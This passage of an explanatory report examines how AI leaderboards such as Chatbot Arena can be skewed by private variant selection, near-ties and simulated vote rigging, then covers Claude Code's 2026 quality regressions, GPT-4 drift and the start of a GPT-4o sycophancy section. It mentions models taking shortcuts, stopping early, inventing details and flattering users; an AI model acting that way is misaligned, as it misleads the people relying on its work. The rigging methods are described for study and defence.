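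Arena added, correctly, that this inflation fades as new votes come in, but a developer wants a high score on launch day. At the time, Arena announced scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the lucky votes that had helped a variant win could also count towards its first public score. New votes might correct that score only after the developer had finished advertising.

The deeper disagreement is over real differences between variants. In its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argued that choosing among them is not a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This defence is fair if voters prefer the variant that is better for users. But in a later study, Arena found only a weak correlation between votes and factual accuracy, so a developer that picks the voters' favourite may gain little in accuracy.

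The researchers had also run a small trial on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right about the noise, because two scores with intervals of about ±21 will often differ by 17 points. But the noise also supports the researchers' argument, since a developer that can keep the higher score gains four places without improving its model. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that voters did prefer one of them.

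Arena denied favouring large developers. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the study, and the researchers say Cohere had never tested a private variant before. They also found no private variants from academic laboratories. This doesn't prove that Arena turned anyone away, but developers that didn't know they could run many tests would have benefited little from being allowed to.

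Arena was right that it had disclosed private testing. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, published a policy on March 1, 2024, that described anonymous tests of unreleased models and private reports of the results, and allowed a developer to withdraw a model during testing. But Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which amounts to an admission that the existing policy had not made this clear.

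The dispute over open models' share was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, not open-weight models such as Llama, which have more restrictive licenses. In the full paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data and open-weight models have 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number. Both sides' figures leave proprietary models with about 60%. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that large laboratories often have several of them. That is a sensible way to run a public website, but it also gives the most data to the developers that are already ahead.

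Arena's objection to the training experiment was partly right. The researchers reported a 112% relative gain on ArenaHard, and Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would improve by a similar amount on the real leaderboard. The experiment makes an advantage likely but doesn't show how large it would be.

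In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that Arena had avoided the most interesting point. Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model that a developer released. That rule stops a developer from quoting a private variant's score for a different model, but the developer can still release the variant with the highest score and keep the other scores private. Willison asked for a footnote on each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores. Readers could then estimate how much of a model's lead was likely to be luck.

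### The policy of April 2026

Arena revised its rules in 2025 and again in 2026. In the mid-2025 version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it openly allowed multiple variants and promised a public list of retired models. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. The policy dated April 30, 2026 keeps the list of retired models but drops the commitment to publish all the votes.

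Under Arena's 2026 rules, a developer that wants a place on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must announce a public release within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena determines that they differ, it will remove the entry until it has tested the released version. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept its experimental Maverick on the leaderboard while releasing a different model, even if it had described the experimental one as a customized version.

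The written confirmation applies only to this early route. A developer can also test a model anonymously, release it in the usual way, and have Arena list it then. In that case, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. This rule is broader than the plan Arena announced in 2025, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. But that plan required 2,000 new votes, and the current policy gives no number.

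The policy also doesn't specify how Arena would discover that two models differ. If a model's weights are open, anyone can run the released files and compare the answers. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, Arena would have to detect a change from the answers alone, and could miss a small one because answers normally vary. Developers may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, for a public model on Arena. The same model could therefore be friendlier or more talkative on Arena than in the product people buy.

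Arena did not adopt the two most restrictive proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish the score of every private variant and to cap the number each developer can test at once, perhaps at three. Developers may still test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests. They can withdraw a private variant before its test is complete, but once Arena has begun testing a public model, it won't stop the test and will publish the result.

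New votes after release remove the part of the selection effect that comes from luck, which is about 9 of the 45 points in the example of 27 unequal variants. They leave the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and a developer that can afford many variants has more chances to find one. Customers benefit from that choice if they want the same things as the voters. If the voters reward emoticons and long answers more than customers do, the identity rule makes the problem worse in one respect, because a developer that wants the rank today has to give its customers the version that won the votes. In 2025 Meta could enter the version that voters liked and release another.

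## How few votes can change a ranking

A rank on Arena can depend on a handful of votes even when every vote is honest and the developer enters one model and releases exactly that model. This fragility arises when two models are so close that a few votes either way decide their order. Someone can also manipulate a ranking by casting dishonest votes, picking prompts or entering extra models to move a favourite up, and near-ties make this easier. A confidence interval shows fragility but not manipulation, because dishonest votes narrow the interval just as honest ones do.

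### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest group of votes whose removal would change first place. The researchers, from MIT and IBM Research, used 57,477 published Chatbot Arena votes. Testing every group would have taken far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirmed every change they report, but the estimate may have missed smaller groups.

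Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes had favored a much weaker model over one of these versions. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's as clearly better both times. Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked, and objects to "noise, user error, or some outlier determining which is the top-ranked LLM".

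Two votes were enough because the gap was tiny. If the other models' scores stay fixed, removing one loss raises a model's strength, β, by about

change in β = p / Σ p(1 − p)

where the p on top is the model's predicted chance of winning the battle it lost, and the sum adds up p(1 − p) over all its battles. Suppose a model has 4,000 battles and p(1 − p) averages 0.2. Removing a loss in a battle that it had a 90% chance of winning adds about 0.2 points to its Arena score, so removing two such losses adds 0.4. The standard error of that score would be about 6 points. A lead that two votes can overturn is therefore far smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in the scores. The formula also explains why the search picked out upsets, since a surprising loss costs a model nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal.

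To test the effect of near-ties, the researchers deleted all the battles of the second-placed model. Changing the top-ranked model then took 38 votes, and it took 63 when they also deleted the battles of the models in third to fifth place. Those 63 votes are 0.1% of the total, which makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because most votes involve neither of the models that swap. They equal 3.5% of the battles of an average model in this dataset, which had about 1,800.

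| Dataset | Votes | Removals that change first place | Removals that change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench (expert voters) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The last column shows how many votes had to be removed to change the set of models that could be first, given Arena's confidence intervals. On Search Arena, removing 25 votes changed that set, while replacing the leader took 61. MT-bench's ranking was the hardest of the five to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to its expert voters and carefully written questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so the top of its ranking was probably less crowded.

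All these figures are worst cases. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other datasets, the leader never changed. Scattered misclicks mostly cancel out. The two-vote result is a good reason to ignore the order of two nearly tied models, but it has little bearing on models 100 points apart.

Enough careless voting can do more damage. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a similar Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Nobody knew how many of Arena's voters were careless, and Arena has since started to exclude people whose votes look arbitrary.

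Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the analysis from removing votes to adding and reversing them. They changed first place in the Chatbot Arena data by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Reversing takes fewer votes because each reversal takes a win from one model and gives it to another. Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to remove only two votes in a dataset of the same size, so all these counts are best read as upper limits. Under a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval had to end up above its rival's, the changes needed about 13 times as many votes on average.

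Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed whole models, as Arena does when it retires one. Removing the most influential model deleted 6.2% of the battles and changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. Arena's choice of which models to keep can therefore reorder the others far more than a few votes would.

### Entering the same model twice

A developer can exploit a ranking's fragility without dishonest votes by listing the same model twice and benefiting from whichever copy scores higher by chance. Both copies appear on the public leaderboard, unlike the private variants that Meta tested before Llama 4. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters three copies, it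 has three of the 12 entries, and its chance rises to 25%.

The MIT researchers used Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 to simulate how adding copies of a model changes its rank. They treated the scores as the models' true strengths, generated new votes from them and added one to five copies of each model in turn. A single copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes for each pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and among models with similar scores.

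### Dishonest votes

Blind voting is supposed to stop people from favouring a company, but it fails if they can recognize a model by its writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a simple program could recognize models. For most of the 22 models tested, the program could tell with over 95% accuracy whether the model had written an answer, using little more than the words in it. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, co-wrote the study.

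The team then simulated an attacker on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for a chosen model whenever the program recognized it and otherwise did not vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues say changing the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes, but the number varied widely. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Near the bottom of the table, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes moved one from 129th to 125th.

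The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site had about 130 models and any particular one appeared in fewer than 2% of battles. A website's operators are much more likely to notice 206,000 prompts than 3,127 votes.

An attacker can waste fewer prompts by also voting in battles between other models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using another copy of Arena's past votes, which covered 129 models. Over 20,000 battles, voting only when the target model appeared raised it by about four places on average, while voting in every battle, with each vote calculated to help that model, raised it by about ten. These battles correspond to the prompts, not the votes, in the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues.

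In one test, Min and colleagues never showed the chosen model, and it still rose by five or six places. These simulations assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where a program had to guess which ones were answering, the average gain was three to five places.

### How a vote between two models can help a third

A model can gain from battles it was not in, for a reason known from the theory of elections. Under a voting rule called the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Supporters of A who fear B can rank a weaker candidate, C, above B. That takes a point from B without changing A's score.

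Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that the Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness, even though Arena's voters compare only two models at a time. When every pair of models has the same number of battles, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their total wins, which amounts to a Borda count. In the example below, each pair has 100 battles. The last column shows the result if six votes for B over C become votes for C.

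| | Honest votes | With six votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 54–46 |
| Total wins for A, B and C | 108, 112, 80 | 108, 106, 86 |

On Arena's scale, B leads A by about 9 points before the change. Afterward, A leads B by about 5, even though no vote in A's battles has changed and B still wins most of its battles against A. Their scores also depend on how well each does against C, and B now does worse against C. The size of the effect varies on the real site because some pairs meet far more often than others.

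An attacker can exploit the same weakness in two other ways. One is to enter extra models that usually beat a rival but lose to the favourite, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination. The other, strategic prompting, is to ask only for things the favourite does well, such as writing in a particular language, and then vote honestly.

Fleisig and colleagues tested all three methods on more than 100,000 real votes for 55 models, adding at most 10,000 votes or prompts, or ten copies of a model. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places, and a simpler version that needed much less computation raised them by up to 15. Nomination raised models by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Prompting also raised models by up to 15 places. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th.

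Nomination and prompting together, without strategic voting, moved one model up 45 places, almost the whole length of the table. Only nine models gained more than ten places this way, so the 45-place rise is a poor guide to what most developers could achieve.

The prompting results may also be too high. To simulate new prompts in a language, the researchers copied existing battles, sometimes from as few as 20. If a model had been lucky in those 20, the copies repeated that luck hundreds of times, whereas new prompts would have corrected it. Consistent with this concern, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. However, prompting by type of task, such as mathematics or creative writing, still raised models by up to 14 places, so small samples probably don't explain the whole effect.

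### Has anyone rigged the live site?

None of these studies documents large-scale rigging of the live site. The researchers changed rankings in simulations based on past votes and avoided distorting the real leaderboard. Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only modest reassurance, because the statement is nearly two years old and a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. The closest thing to a live attack was a small test in October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated queries past Arena's bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid helping any model.

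The main text leaderboard would be much harder to manipulate than the simulated ones. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They added 10% more votes, which would be about 500,000 on the text leaderboard, since it has more than 5 million. That is a long extrapolation, because their largest test had only about twice as many votes as the original data. Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one they simulated.

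A new model's score is easier to change than the overall vote totals suggest. Suppose a model has won 720 of its first 1,200 battles against opponents of equal strength. Another 60 wins from dishonest votes would raise its score by about 14 points, nearly the whole gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in September 2026. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker would encounter the model sooner. Later honest votes would dilute the extra wins, but a brief change may be enough for a launch announcement or a bet on the rankings.

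### What the defences cost

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users. It was adding logins and stronger tests for bots. Such measures force an attacker to acquire many accounts or pay people to vote. They also put off honest visitors who don't want to identify themselves, and people may ask different questions once they have logged in. If the visitors who stay differ from those who leave, the ranking becomes more secure but represents fewer people.

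Arena can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In simulations, this caught people who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Huang, Nasr and colleagues considered publishing slightly wrong scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger changes to the scores made copiers easier to detect but also misled honest readers more.

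Another option is to discard votes that contradict the existing scores. When Min and colleagues tried this, the attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also discard sincere votes for lower-scored models, which an underrated new model needs in order to rise.

Limits on near-duplicate models would make strategic nomination harder, but Arena often can't inspect a model's weights, and a developer could disguise a copy with small changes. A strict limit would also exclude useful comparisons, such as the same model at two effort settings. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. Arena would then lower the score of any model that outscored one its developer had ranked higher, so a lucky second copy could not overtake the first. This works without identifying copies, but a developer may not know which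 of its models voters will prefer, or may misstate the order to protect a model that could win a smaller category. The researchers therefore propose ignoring the developer's order once there are enough votes to separate the models' scores.

Changing the weights of votes or prompts can help too. The Pacific island state of Nauru uses a version of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Political scientists have found that strategic voting and nomination work less well there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary count. A similar change to the Bradley-Terry calculation cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Extra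 prompts in Hungarian would then add little, but someone has to choose the groups, and a language that few visitors use could count as much as English.

Arena could also make attacks less effective by publishing even fewer of its votes. In Min and colleagues' more realistic simulation, an attacker with access to past votes gained about five places on average, while one who had only the published scores gained about three. But without published votes, nobody outside Arena could have done the fragility studies or discovered that two votes separated first place from second.

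## Claude Code complaints that Anthropic's tests missed

People who use a model at work every day can notice when it changes, whereas Arena's voters judge it by an answer or two. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's staff attributed much of this to settings that users could change. On April 23 the company confirmed that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse, and that neither its tests nor its employees' daily use had at first reproduced the problems.

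### The complaints and the first answers

Users complained that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and stopped before finishing. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set Claude Code to maximum effort and still found it "extremely sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

The most detailed complaint came on April 2 from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reports that she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), shows that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently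 read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted Claude more than six times as often.

These counts are better evidence than recollection, because the software logged each action as it happened. But the user's work changed too, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The early period also contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later one. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this is weak evidence because the user had added each phrase it looked for after Claude had used that phrase. The user also had Claude write the report, which ends with "Please give me back my ability to think", so its interpretations are hardly neutral.

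Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He explained that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, but that this did not reduce the reasoning. He also pointed to two real changes, both of which users could reverse. On February 9 Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort level.

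A few hours later, Cherny read five sessions that a user had identified by number. All of them had run at high effort, so the lower default effort could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, and Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns. He suggested switching it off, but one user who tried this soon reported similar failures. Anthropic's later explanation does not mention adaptive thinking. Yet adaptive thinking fits the start of the decline in Laurenzo's logs better than any of the three confirmed causes, since Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of February 16.

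Anthropic's staff rejected the wider accusation more firmly. Cherny said the claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code was false. On April 11, his colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that Anthropic degraded its models to cope with demand and said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. Anthropic had fixed a bug that made Claude lose track of its own reasoning on April 10.

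### The three causes

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong. It describes three overlapping changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less reasoning unless the user raised the setting |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
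| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Lower score on a coding evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss. An average over many tasks can also hide a larger loss on the hardest ones. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. The postmortem dates the reversal to April 7, although the changelog entry that VentureBeat found for that day covers only business customers and those who pay for the API.

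The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the cache would be gone and Anthropic would have to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic planned to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

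Instead, Claude Code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also prevented Anthropic from reusing the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances so fast.

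This bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

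The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limits in place. A small drop on one test out of several could be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but removing the line had little downside.

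Anthropic says that none of the three changes affected the API. An outsider who repeated its published benchmarks through the API could therefore have gotten the expected scores while Claude Code was working poorly for users. The company has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version, that it will test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model, and that it will release risky changes gradually. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the postmortem but pointed out to LeadDev that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

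### Why a partial fault is hard to detect

A fault that affects a small share of sessions barely changes the average. Suppose that 10% of sessions normally fail, and that a fault doubles the failure rate to 20% in one session out of every 20. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

To detect a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about this many sessions in each group:

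n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 10% and 10.5%, n is about 58,000. If the tester knows which sessions are at risk and compares only those sessions against normal ones, the rates are 10% and 20%, and n falls to about 200.

Anthropic has enough traffic for the larger comparison. But few sessions leave a reliable record of whether they failed, and a change in the mix of users or tasks could easily move the failure rate by half a point. Test suites usually have far fewer than 58,000 tasks. Even a suite that large would miss the caching bug if none of its tasks left a session idle.

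An independent tracker has the same difficulty. Marginlab runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code, and according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's result has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 1,400 tasks, about a month's worth, the threshold is 2.3 points. The brevity instruction lasted four days, or about 200 tasks, so only a change of at least roughly 7 points would have been significant.

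The affected users see twice as many failures as before, but they can't be sure why. Suppose the fault always hits the same 5% of users, and everyone runs 20 sessions. About 59% of the affected users will have four or more failures, but so will 13% of everyone else, by chance. There are so many more unaffected users that they will make up about four-fifths of the people with four or more failures. Their reports would be accurate, but the fault would not have caused the failures they describe. This helps explain why Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

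### What users got right and wrong

Users were right that quality had fallen, though many wrongly concluded that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model. According to the postmortem, the faults were in the harness and its settings. Outsiders can't inspect the model to confirm this, but the caching bug would cause the kind of forgetfulness that users described.

Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. Lower effort saves computing power as well as time, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure. The company maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence when it reduced the default effort, so its claim is consistent with the postmortem only if "models" excludes the settings Anthropic chooses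 for them. That distinction matters for finding the fault, but Claude Code customers pay for the model and its settings together.

Some measurements that seemed to support the users were poor. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" it. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. April 12 was also a poor date for catching the real faults, because Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug and restored high effort for at least some customers, and had not yet added the brevity instruction.

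Two other figures in Nolan's report are no more conclusive. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. This compares two models and doesn't measure any change in Claude Code during March. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure is more relevant because it measures a change in quality, but nobody can check it without the tasks, dates and settings.

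### Anthropic's bugs of 2025

Users had also been right the previous summer. In August 2025, Anthropic confirmed that a faulty software update had degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because such complaints often prove unfounded. The investigation then widened, and Anthropic's official incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding affected models on September 12.

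The postmortem that September described three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 from August 5, until a change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%, according to InfoQ (2025). The second bug corrupted some output with odd characters or broken code, and the third made the system select poorer output more often than it should have. Anthropic reported that the first bug had misdirected at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users, so a fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of customers.

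Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports seem contradictory. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. The company also wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In both years, users who suspected a deliberate cut in quality went beyond the evidence, but they had noticed real faults that Anthropic's own checks had missed.

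### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023 many people believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions from March and June of that year, both of which OpenAI still offered. In one test, each version had to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

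The first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Because every number in the test was prime, this change looked like a collapse in ability. When they added 500 composites, all the models did about equally badly.

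Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model's capability is different from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive initial training, which developers don't repeat. Developers can change its behaviour much more cheaply through later fine-tuning, so a model may still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost any capability.

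The March version still did far better after Chen and colleagues added composites to their study, probably because their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor had used products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version therefore seems to have had some real skill that the harder test didn't reveal.

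But the June version failed largely because its behaviour changed. It did not follow the request to reason step by step, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap came from reasoning that the June version did not write out. A different prompt might have brought that reasoning back.

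That is little help to someone whose software depended on the old behaviour, and it gives no reassurance about safety, because a developer can change what a model will do without changing what it can do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name on a system card may therefore come to refer to a model that behaves differently from the one the developer tested.

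### Why the number of complaints misleads

Complaints about Claude Code would probably have increased in early 2026 even without a fault, because Anthropic had many more customers as its annualized revenue more than tripled in about four months. Anthropic also tightened its usage limits on March 26, the day it released the caching bug. Subscribers now used up their allowances faster on weekday mornings, California time, and Anthropic expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Someone whose allowance ran out early the next day could have blamed the new limits, the bug or both.

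News of one complaint also prompts others. On April 11, screenshots of Laurenzo's analysis spread on the social network X. A few days earlier, another popular post had claimed that someone had measured that Claude had become 67% "dumber". The same figure appears in Laurenzo's analysis as an estimate of how much shorter Claude's reasoning had become, which is not a measure of intelligence. Thousands of people can repeat such a number without adding evidence, and people who read it may start to blame ordinary mistakes on the reported decline.

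Rising expectations may also explain some complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that users had grown used to abilities that once amazed them and were noticing more flaws. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, had favoured that explanation for the complaints about GPT-4. The explanation is plausible, especially since people can misjudge even how quickly they work with AI tools. But it fits any complaint about declining quality, so it can also become an excuse for ignoring a real fault.

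A competitor could also organize complaints, and readers usually can't tell whether a stranger who posts one has used the product. Neither Nolan nor VentureBeat reported such a campaign against Claude Code, although OpenAI's revenue chief had claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic was short of computing power, which added to the speculation.

A lack of complaints can also hide real problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that people notice poor work when they are watching Claude, but in an automated process the damage may not appear until three tasks later. By then they may not connect it with Claude.

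### What makes a user report useful

Anthropic credited its users with helping it find the faults, especially those who used the product's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". Cherny used a session number to look up the effort setting and rule out one explanation within hours, which he could not have done from angry posts alone.

Dates and version numbers matter in a user report because Claude Code changes often. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists ten releases between April 10 and April 18, so "it got worse last week" could refer to any of several versions. A good user report also gives the model, the effort setting and whether the session was new or resumed. Logs from before the trouble began provide a baseline, as they did for Laurenzo, though the comparison is less reliable if the work has changed since then.

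The best test is to give the same prompt and starting files to the old and new versions, several times each. Publishing the material lets others find mistakes. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could identify the weakness in the prime-number test and repeat it with composite numbers.

A weaker case followed the April postmortem. A Reddit user reported that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, which anyone with access to the prompt could check. The user also reported better results from a script that counteracted the instructions. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis but cited no measured comparison of work done with and without the script.

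An ideal report of the caching bug would have come from someone who left a session for two hours, returned to find that Claude had forgotten why it was making its edits, and then showed that the same task went normally without a break. Anthropic would then have known which sessions to examine. In the example above, knowing this reduces the number needed in each group from 58,000 to about 200.

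## GPT-4o and the limits of user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Many people seemed to like the change, whereas users of Claude Code had complained when it became worse to work with. User ratings helped to cause the sycophancy, and further signs of approval persuaded OpenAI to release the update.

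### The update of April 25

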